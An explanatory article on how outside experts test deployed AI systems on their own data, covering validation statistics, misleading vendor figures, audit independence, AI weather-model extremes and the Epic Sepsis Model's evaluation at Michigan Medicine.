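# Testing deployed AI systems on outside experts' own data

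## Why outside experts test a system on their own data

A hospital that has bought software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can run the software over the records of its own past patients and count how many of the sepsis cases it would have flagged. Statisticians call this *external validation*, which means measuring a finished system on data from a source that was not used to build it. Other organisations do the same with face search, eye-screening software, legal research tools and chatbots. The *vendor* is the company or other body that makes or supplies the system. An *outside evaluator* is a person or body that tests the system but did not build it and is not under the vendor's control. An outside evaluator can do this with only *black-box access*, the ability to send inputs and read outputs without seeing how the system works inside.

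The practice is still uncommon, at least in medicine. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 scoping review, found external or multicentre validation in only 15 (5.5%) of the records in its core set.

### Definitions and a worked count

Counting sepsis cases requires a definition of sepsis. Billing codes, doctors' notes and formal clinical criteria will identify overlapping but different groups of patients. An *operationalisation* is the rule that turns a concept such as "sepsis" or "match" into something countable. Applying the rule gives the *reference standard*, the answer the evaluator treats as correct when scoring the system's outputs.

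Many systems produce a score, and the *threshold* is the score above which the system raises an alert or returns a match. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alarm over 1,000 past patients, of whom 100 had sepsis (the numbers are invented):

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No sepsis | 90 | 810 | 900 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. *Specificity* is one minus the false positive rate, here 90%. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate. A vendor who quotes only sensitivity therefore tells a buyer very little, because any system can reach 100% sensitivity with a low enough threshold.

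The *AUC* does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the system scores a random true case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it does not show how many alerts nurses will have to respond to. For that reason *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are right) at the thresholds clinicians would actually use. In the table, 60 of 150 alerts are right, or 40%. If the same alarm were used in a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, it would raise 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 11% would be right.

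Totals can also hide a *failure region*, a describable set of inputs or conditions where a system's error rate is much worse than its average. Suppose 20 of the 100 sepsis patients were on a ward where blood results arrive late, and the alarm flagged two of them. Sensitivity is 10% on that ward and 72.5% elsewhere, but the table still shows 60% overall. With only 20 patients, some of the gap could be due to chance, so an evaluator who suspects a failure region needs more cases from it.

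### How an accurate figure can mislead

A vendor can report a number that is correct to the last decimal and still leave the buyer expecting the wrong thing.

Developers usually test a system on a held-back part of the data they collected. That part shares the quirks of the rest, so the test can overstate how well the system works elsewhere. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) demonstrated this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They rebuilt the kind of model that research groups had recently published for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so a model could separate positive from negative images by recognizing which collection they came from. The models did well on held-back images from the same two collections but lost half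 of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They were academic replicas, not commercial products, but the mechanism would work the same way in a product.

The vendor also chooses how to define the outcome. LexisNexis advertised its legal research assistant, Lexis+ AI, as giving "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two rival tools from Thomson Reuters. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not select them based on the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, the three tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The LexisNexis claim holds only if a hallucination means a link to a document that does not exist. When the team asked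 Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case decided by another judge. LexisNexis later said that it did not promise perfection, only that the linked citations were free of hallucination. The rates describe the products as they stood in spring 2024, not current ones, but the two definitions would still differ even if every rate had since fallen.

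Unflattering results may also go unpublished. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, searched seven journals for papers on classification algorithms and found 55 that compared methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that its new method did worse than existing ones. Of the 12 papers that compared only existing methods, five named no clear winner.

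That pattern can arise without fraud. Researchers look for a data set on which their idea does well, or tune the idea to the data they have. They look for bugs in their own code but tend to accept a poor result from a competitor's. In *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, Boulesteix and Eugster (2012) imagined ten teams trying the same useless idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, the ninth gets lucky, and the tenth tunes its method until it comes out ahead. Readers see only the two successes, both honestly measured. The survey covered academics, but vendors can make all the same choices and also have a product to sell.

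Test questions can also leak into training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists leakage among the known weaknesses of benchmarks, the fixed public test sets developers use to compare models.

### What outsiders bring

As a remedy, Boulesteix and colleagues proposed leaving the real comparison to other people. They called a comparison neutral if it is the main point of the article, its authors are reasonably neutral, and they choose the criteria, methods and data sets rationally. Someone who published a competing method six months ago is unlikely to be neutral. They drew a parallel with medicine, where nobody would accept journals that published small early trials of new drugs but never the large later ones.

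Boulesteix and Eugster acknowledged that many such studies include no more than 10 or 15 data sets, probably too few, and that researchers process every data set in the same standard way, often without much knowledge of what the variables mean. Experts who test on their own data largely avoid the second problem. A hospital's staff, for example, know which ward sends its blood samples late and what a blank field in the record usually means. But one hospital provides only one data set, so the first problem remains.

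Still, a hospital needs to test a system on its own patients' data. The Epic Sepsis Model is an alarm that the records company Epic supplies to American hospitals. External validations of its first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The next hospital could not have predicted from the published figures where in that range its own result would fall. The second version has done better, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in four health systems, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found large differences between institutions and advised each hospital to run its own validation.

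Outsiders also have cases that the vendor lacks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that developers cannot find all the critical flaws themselves, especially when customers use a system in settings that nobody considered during development. It argues that outside researchers bring a wider range of subject knowledge, independence and speed.

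The evaluator's independence is the reason for outside testing that most needs checking. Outside evaluators don't have to protect the product they test, but they may sell a rival one, work for one side in a lawsuit, or want a striking paper. Registering the questions and scoring rules beforehand, as Magesh and colleagues did with their queries, limits how much these interests can bias the results.

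### Testing or explanation

Some critics think that measuring a system's performance misses what people are owed. Holm (2023), a philosopher writing on opaque AI in medicine, distinguishes two positions. On the "Validation View", it is enough that a system has passed established standards for safety and reliability. On the "Explanation View", which Holm defends, clinicians must also have access to an explanation of why the system produced its output.

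In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) prefer rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct route to the safety that people hope to get from explanations. They criticise after-the-fact explanations, such as a heat map that colours the part of an X-ray that most influenced the output. A doctor who sees a coloured patch still has to guess what about it mattered, and may guess whatever makes the output look sensible. They do not reject explanations entirely, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a write-up of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends them for auditing and monitoring systems, where an analyst looks for patterns over many cases.

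Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also distrusts after-the-fact explanations but draws a different conclusion. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, users cannot trust it, because they do not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. It may also match the model's outputs while relying on different factors. For example, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both correlated with race, could be wrongly explained as flagging someone for being black, even though race was never an input.

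Rudin's remedy is to build models that people can read from the start. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The effect of such a ban would depend on how often one does. Rudin reports that she has never encountered a high-stakes application that needed a black box. But her best evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, and she concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

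*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends after-the-fact explanations against the complaint that they only approximate the system's reasoning. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) rejects the choice between evaluation and explanation as a false dichotomy. It argues that thorough evaluation should be the default and that the need for explanation is a separate question.

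Cinà and colleagues seem right about this, because testing a model and reading it catch different faults. Testing yields error rates and can expose a failure whose cause nobody has guessed, which reading a model cannot do. For example, a rule about prior arrests looks the same in a county where the police arrest people for different things, and only a count of outcomes will show whether the rule still predicts anything there. Rudin's own case against COMPAS relies on measured error rates.

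Reading a model, on the other hand, can reveal flaws that a test set would not. COMPAS, for example, does not consider how serious the current crime is. A judge could see that at once in a transparent model but might never notice it in a table of error rates. Explanations can also show that a model reached the right answer for a bad reason. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both collections of X-rays. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could score well at the new hospitals partly by identifying men. They concluded that external validation alone may not catch a badly behaved model.

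Their study also used the two methods together. Heat maps highlighted the small markers that show left and right on an X-ray. The team then swapped markers between positive and negative images, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This swap, an ordinary black-box test, confirmed the suspicion from the heat maps that the markers affected the predictions. Outside experts usually cannot make a vendor rebuild a product already on sale as three rules, but they can often run that kind of test.

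### Who runs the test, and on what

Writers on auditing classify tests by who carries them out. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European AI audits, defines a first-party audit as one done by the vendor, a second-party audit as one done by a contractor the vendor pays, and a third-party audit as one done by an independent organisation with no contract with the vendor. Other papers use the terms differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired auditor "external", whereas *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reserves that word for people with no contractual ties to the vendor. It also classes any party to a contract with the vendor as second-party, which would group a hospital testing software it has licensed with a consultant paid by the vendor, although their interests are opposed.

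It is more useful to ask who pays for a test, who chooses its questions and who can withhold the results. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of the hiring-software company HireVue, where HireVue controlled publication and conflicting accounts of the findings followed. Testers who are independent of the vendor can still miss important questions. Raji and colleagues also report that NIST, the US government's standards institute, tested face recognition regularly for years but did not measure differences between demographic groups until after an outside audit called Gender Shades had done so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for disclosure of financial ties and for auditors who set their own metrics instead of checking the ones a company has selected.

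Even a fully independent evaluator may have only the vendor's records to work with. Self-driving cars are the standard example. California has required companies to report disengagements, which occur when the automated system gives up control during testing or a human driver takes over. Lin and colleagues point out that these reports can be accurate and still not show which company's cars are safer, because each company chose its own vehicles and roads. Crash counts are also hard to compare, since a company that drives more miles has more chances to crash. An early study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo cars could use crash rates per mile because Waymo had the mileage data. Someone who re-analyses such records can correct the arithmetic or find a fairer comparison group, but cannot recover an event that nobody logged or test the car on a road it never drove. Choosing new test conditions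 requires being able to give the system new inputs.

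## How changing sample size, missing data and definitions shows where a system fails

An evaluator who can give a system new inputs can experiment on it by changing one condition, keeping the others constant and counting the errors again. Most of the work happens before the evaluator enters the first input.

### The procedure

The system has to stay the same throughout the test. The evaluator records the version, settings and threshold, because an update halfway through would split the test into two smaller ones. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the evaluator can send the same few dozen inputs on the first and last days and check that the outputs match.

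The next step is to list conditions that could affect the system's performance. Nurses and radiologists can usually name several from experience, and the vendor's manual and old complaints supply others. Lin and colleagues recommend an "evaluation contract", which spells out the claim the test should support, including the outcome, the population, the working conditions and what the system must contend with.

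Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, tested an outside developer's chest X-ray classifier that was meant to move abnormal X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team defined the intended use, listed the kinds of image that might cause trouble, worked out how many of each it needed, labelled 410 images and ran them through the classifier. The developer had reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%. The team measured 75.2% and 82.9% on 250 ordinary local images. Sensitivity was between 50% and 52.5% on images with critical findings, unusual findings or only a single finding. A radiologist who reviewed the mistakes found that the software had missed an obvious pneumomediastinum, which is air in the middle of the chest that can signal a surgical emergency.

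An evaluator can vary a condition by altering the input, for example by blurring an X-ray or deleting a blood result, and comparing the system's outputs before and after. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the markers on their X-rays. Nothing else has changed, so the alteration must explain any difference, but an artificially blurred image may not look much like one from a bad machine. The evaluator can instead compare real cases that already differ, such as patients from the day shift and the night shift. These cases are realistic, but if the night patients are also sicker, the evaluator can't tell whether the shift or the severity of illness raised the error rate.

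Changing one condition at a time can miss failures that appear only when two conditions change together. In an invented example, an alarm misses 10% of cases normally, 13% at night and 14% when blood results come late, but 45% when results come late at night. An evaluator who tested late results only on day-shift patients would see misses rise only from 10% to 14%. Testing conditions in pairs, after testing each one alone, can reveal the larger failure. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* describes a real pattern of this kind in chest X-ray classifiers, which missed disease more often in underserved groups and more often still in patients who belonged to several such groups.

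The evaluator then plots the error rate against each condition. A sudden jump suggests a cut-off inside the software or a point where some data stop arriving. A steady slope suggests that the system gets worse as its inputs grow less like its training data. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) found such a slope when it tested 336 emulators, which are machine-learning stand-ins for parts of a climate model. Each was trained on one season in one region and tested on the other seasons. Over 1,008 tests, error rose with the statistical distance between the training and test seasons, whatever the region or the emulator's design.

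### Sample size

An evaluator can vary the number of test cases, such as patients, faces or storms, or the amount of information in each one, such as the hours of vital signs, the sharpness of a photograph or the size of a DNA sample. Adding cases makes the measured error rate more precise without changing the system's outputs, while cutting the information in each input changes the outputs. To test for the second effect, an evaluator could take 500 patients with two days of records and run the alarm on the last 48, 24, 12 and 6 hours before the same decision point. Every run uses the same 500 patients, so a smaller test cannot explain a fall in sensitivity.

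For the number of test cases there is a simple formula. If a system flags a share *p* of *n* true cases, the 95% confidence interval extends about this far on either side of *p*:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At a measured sensitivity of 90%, it gives:

| True cases | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points | 81.7% to 98.3% |
| 500 | 2.6 points | 87.4% to 92.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.8 points | 89.2% to 90.8% |

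Ten times as many cases make the interval only about three times narrower. *n* counts only true cases, so if 2% of patients have the condition, an *n* of 500 requires the records of about 25,000 patients. The cases must also be independent, because a hundred hourly readings from one patient give less information than one reading from each of a hundred patients.

Evaluators need less precision to detect a large failure than a small one. Trillium had only 40 images with critical findings, so the interval around its 52.5% sensitivity was wide, from about 36% to 68%, but all of it was far below the developer's 95.9%. Detecting smaller differences takes many more images. Sanayei and colleagues calculated that an evaluator needs 68 abnormal images for an 80% chance of showing that a system with a true sensitivity of 95% does better than 85%, and 203 for the same chance of showing that it does better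 than 90%.

Subgroups often contain few cases, even in big studies. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports no notable differences in performance between subgroups in a test on 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. For women screened on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI than without it, but this estimate came from 35 cases and its interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference.

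If a test finds no failures, the formula gives a half-width of zero, which is wrong. The *rule of three* applies instead. After *n* cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the failure rate *f* that would produce *n* cases in a row without a failure only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 cases without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be about 1%. Lin and colleagues note that proving differences in rare, severe outcomes of automated driving takes hundreds of millions of miles, and the rule shows why. A fleet that drove 300 million miles without a death would have shown only that it causes fewer than about one death per 100 million miles.

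Random test cases are also a poor way to find a small failure region. Suppose a region holds 2% of cases and the system fails on 30% of them. Each random case has a 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6% chance of revealing the failure, so 200 random cases will miss it about 30% of the time (0.994^200 ≈ 0.30). Otherwise, the evaluator will typically see one or two failures, with no reason to connect them. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 500 random cases, but only nine if the evaluator already suspects the region and draws cases directly from it.

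This is the main reason to hand-pick difficult cases, as Trillium did with 160 of its images. But hand-picked cases do not give the overall error rate unless the evaluator weights each kind of case by how common it is in practice.

### Missing data

Some inputs have missing data, such as a patient's record with no blood result. Evaluators can test the effect directly by taking complete records, deleting one field at a time and rerunning the system. If the software fills the blank with a normal value, a very sick patient can look healthy. But blanks in real records do not occur at random. A doctor who sees nothing wrong may not order the test, so the missing result is itself information about the patient. Deleting fields from complete records does not reproduce this, so evaluators should also compare real patients who have the field with those who lack it.

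The vendor's training data can also lack whole kinds of cases. This is harder to test, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. Some of the best experiments come from weather forecasting, where several leading models and their training data are public. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced by combining observations with a physics-based model.

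Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such a gap on purpose in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*. They trained FourCastNet, a publicly available model, on weather from 1979 to 2015, then trained a second version without any sample in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) of Category 3 and above. To check whether a smaller training set alone would do harm, they trained a third version on a set of the same size that kept the strong storms and lost other samples at random. A fourth version lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific, and a fifth only in the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested all 25 models on 20 Category 5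 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The versions trained on strong storms everywhere forecast the Category 5 cyclones fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without any strong storms failed. Once a real cyclone neared the strength of the strongest in that version's training data, the forecast cyclone almost stopped strengthening. If the forecast began when the cyclone was already stronger than that, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output signalled that the forecast was unreliable. Yet this version scored about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of storms, so a buyer who saw only those scores could not have told the versions apart.

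The versions that lacked strong storms from only one ocean did much better. They forecast intensification for every test storm in that ocean, and the version without strong Western Pacific storms roughly matched the full model on three of the 13 test storms there. Every training set still included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help, probably because different physics drives them. The model seems to have needed examples of the same kind of storm, though not necessarily from the same ocean.

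Sun and colleagues tested one model and one kind of weather. Each training run took about a week on four high-end processors, and outside evaluators can rarely retrain a vendor's product anyway.

Outsiders can test a model, without changing it, on cases beyond the range of its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues did this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026; first posted in 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For each square of a global grid and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, roughly the AI models' training period. They counted any later value beyond those limits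 as a record. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land.

Over the whole year, all three AI models beat HRES on wind, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature, for most forecast lengths. But on record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, and its lead was widest in short-range forecasts. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have "a structural extrapolation problem", with a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in the training data. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

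Two replies from October 2026 dispute that diagnosis. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that developers train such AI models to minimise squared error. When several futures are possible, the models do this best by forecasting the average, which is milder than the most extreme of them. HRES computes a single possible future, which can be extreme, so the comparison mixed up the type of forecast with its quality.

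Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, add that looking only at record days makes even a perfect forecast of the average seem biased. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to fall anywhere between 36°C and 40°C (invented numbers). The best forecast of the average is 38°C. Days hotter than 39°C will average 39.5°C, so the forecast looks 1.5 degrees too low on those days, and 1.8 degrees too low on days hotter than 39.6°C. The shortfall grows with the margin, as Zhang and colleagues observed, even though this forecast has no ceiling.

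Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. They also used measures that count false alarms, and they repeated one comparison on cases they chose by forecast instead of outcome. HRES again did better, but these checks still compared forecasts of an average with a single run.

Both replies therefore compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with newer AI models that also issue an *ensemble*, a set of several dozen possible forecasts. For heat in 2022, Wessel and colleagues found that between 39% and 45% of records lay above every forecast in the physics ensemble, against 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 also did 24% better on heat records three days ahead by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 or 0). A standard statistical correction reduced the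 physics ensemble's missed records to between 9% and 16%, similar to the AI models. But the corrected forecasts then predicted records too often, so counting misses alone would have made them look better than they were.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found that four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records, while results for wind were mixed. The advantage for heat generally grew with the margin by which the record was broken, but only 28 heat readings remained at the largest margin, and some may have come from the same heatwave. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement on heat records two days ahead came from occasions when no record fell and it had given a record less probability than the physics ensemble had. When records did fall, its forecasts were about 3% worse than the physics ensemble's.

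These results contradict, at least for heat, Zhang and colleagues' expectation that ensemble models would probably have the same trouble beyond their training data. Their finding about the older models still matters, because users who receive only a forecast of the average will get one that is too mild on the worst days, whatever the cause.

The replies don't refute the cyclone experiment. A local record can be ordinary somewhere else, so a model trained on 38°C days in Spain may correctly forecast the first one in Siberia. Sun and colleagues also found that similar events from elsewhere partly make up for missing ones, but they had deleted strong cyclones from the entire tropics. Newer models forecast cyclones better, but their training data included strong ones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. FGN, the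 model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. Its peak winds were still too weak, and the physics ensemble forecast them more accurately.

In another experiment with deliberate gaps, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld the most extreme storms from a generator of artificial rainstorms, which still produced many storms beyond the limit of its training set. This was easier than forecasting because the generator received each storm's initial rainfall and was set to produce extremes. Success with one kind of gap is weak evidence about another, so an evaluator should test each kind that matters.

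### Definitions

The evaluator can also leave the system and its inputs alone and change only the rule for counting. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alarm on 1,000 past patients and it raises 180 alerts, at most one per patient. The evaluator scores the same alerts against two definitions of sepsis (all numbers invented):

| Definition | Cases | Flagged | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that are right |
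|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | 60 | 45 | 75% | 25% |
| Clinical criteria | 100 | 50 | 50% | 28% |

Sensitivity falls by 25 percentage points even though no output has changed. The share of alerts that are correct rises slightly, and the false positive rate is 14.4% under both definitions.

The difference between the two rows can suggest where the system fails. If every patient with a billing code also meets the clinical criteria, the second definition adds 40 patients, and the alarm flagged only five of them, or 12.5%. The alarm may mostly catch sepsis that doctors had already recognised and recorded, and miss the cases they overlooked, where it would be most useful. Or the criteria may be too loose, and many of the 40 never had sepsis. A clinician who read those 40 records could probably tell which explanation is right.

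Trillium's disappointing result may also be partly due to a difference in definitions. The developer's software looked for ten kinds of chest abnormality, while the hospital wanted to know about any abnormality and included bullets and organs on the wrong side of the body in its search for unusual cases. The developer's 95.9% could be accurate for its ten categories, but the hospital's definition is the relevant one for a radiologist sorting a queue.

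Even the estimated temperature on a given day depends on the reference data set. ERA5 is one estimate of past weather, and the starting point of each HRES forecast is another. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES data, but only 317,268 appeared in both. WeatherNext 2 clearly beat the physics ensemble on records when scored against the HRES data, but did better on some measures and worse on others when scored against ERA5. AI models pick up the quirks of their training data, and developers had given WeatherNext 2 extra training on the HRES data. Wessel and colleagues also used readings from 5,778 weather stations as a third reference. WeatherNext 2 again beat the physics ensemble, but its advantage on records three days ahead was 10% instead of 24%.

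Zhang and colleagues had mostly scored each side against its own data set, using ERA5 for the AI models and the HRES data for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring all the models against the same reference. On heat and cold records two days ahead, the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when that reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when it was the HRES data. On wind records, HRES did best with either reference.

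The choice of score can also reverse a test's conclusion. In an experiment from *TailWeather* (2026), a correction to FourCastNet's forecasts cut the typical error in wind speed a week ahead by 30% to 55%, but it made the forecasts worse at detecting extreme events for every hazard, forecast length and test year.

Definitions can also be too coarse to show where a system fails. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for cases where a good average hides poor performance on a subgroup that the labels don't distinguish. It reports relative performance differences of more than 20% on clinically important subgroups. Hidden stratification is especially likely when a subgroup is rare, is poorly labelled or has only subtle signs.

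Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. A classifier can score well by recognising tubes and still miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. For this reason, Trillium's team collected 20 images of collapsed lungs with a tube and 20 without.

Easy cases can also inflate an average. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* examined a model that checks whether tubes and lines are in the right place. The model detected the devices with AUCs above 0.99, but its AUCs for judging their position were 0.86 to 0.91 on images that contained a device. Position scores over all images are higher because the model also gets credit for the many images with no device to judge.

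*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out that testing subgroups separately requires a record of what defines them, such as the patient's sex or the make of scanner. Trillium could not compare ethnic groups because it does not routinely record ethnicity. If nobody has thought of the right subgroup, software can search for groups of patients on whom a model does badly, and *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* proposes one way to do this. But the more subgroups an evaluator checks, the more will appear to fail by chance.

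### Errors that evaluators make

Ten conditions make 45 pairs, so testing every condition and every pair takes 55 comparisons. If the system works equally well everywhere and the evaluator uses the usual 5% standard of significance, two or three of the 55 can be expected to look like failures by chance. Small subgroups also make differences look larger than they are. For example, if an alarm's real sensitivity is 80% on each of 20 wards, and each ward has 25 true cases, the worst ward will typically show about 65%. An evaluator who publishes that figure has counted correctly, but the ward's low result is due to chance.

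An outside evaluator's labels can be wrong too, and for rare conditions a few wrong labels can greatly distort the results. Suppose an alarm flags 90% of 100 patients with a disease and 10% of 900 patients without it. The evaluator correctly labels all 100 true cases but mislabels 2% of the healthy patients, 18 people, as cases. The alarm flags about two of those 18, so it appears to have caught 92 of 118 cases. Its sensitivity then appears to be 78% instead of 90%, and the vendor could rightly dispute that result. At Trillium, the labels for ordinary images came from radiologists' reports, which a radiologist then verified. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that reports are cheaper to review than images but often omit findings or describe them imprecisely.

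One way to guard against chance findings is to fix the analysis, including the conditions, the definitions and the size of difference that would count as a failure, before seeing the results. The team with the rainstorm generator set its rule for withholding storms before generating any, so it could not have tuned the rule to the outcome. For a similar reason, Wessel and colleagues used historical data to set their thresholds for extreme heat.

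Evaluators can also correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% standard by that number, so each of 55 comparisons would have to meet a standard of about 0.09%. This strict standard will miss some real failures. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the *m* results by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, with the smallest first. It then finds the last result whose p-value is at most 5% times its rank divided by *m*, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted findings should be false.

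Wessel and colleagues applied this method to 420 comparisons with the physics ensemble, and all 420 passed. But all the comparisons used the HRES data as the reference, and the ranking became much less clear against ERA5. Correcting for multiple comparisons accounts for chance findings but not for a questionable reference standard, which the evaluator has to check by rescoring the same outputs against another one.

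Fixing everything in advance means missing failures that nobody thought to list. The usual compromise is to search half the data freely and test whatever turns up on the other half, although halving the number of cases makes every interval about 1.4 times wider. Testing on new data is better still. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison on the weather of 2018 and found the same pattern, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. But the repeat used the same design, so it could not expose the problem of comparing an average with a single run, which other teams exposed with a different design.

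## A sepsis alarm tested by a hospital that used it

Sepsis damages the body's organs, and one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, which cites the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and no single test can diagnose it.

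Epic built the Epic Sepsis Model to warn hospital staff of sepsis sooner. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's records software. The company developed the model's first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model applies fixed weights to a patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, blood results, medications and procedures, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 or 20 minutes. An alert appears when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

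Hospitals could turn the alarm on inside software they already had. By mid-2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Little public evidence showed how well it worked. Bennett, Russell and colleagues had tested it on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), and found an AUC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the warning score the hospitals already used. But one of the researchers worked for Epic, so the test was not independent.

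### The first independent test

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, also had a licence. According to Healthcare Innovation, Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher there, chaired a committee overseeing the hospital's use of machine learning and became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools performed. In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues published what they called the first independent validation of the alarm.

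The researchers studied 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if the patient met the CDC's surveillance criteria. It also counted if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ damage, all within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score the model had produced before the patient met the definition.

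The AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in a sample with more than 2,500 cases.

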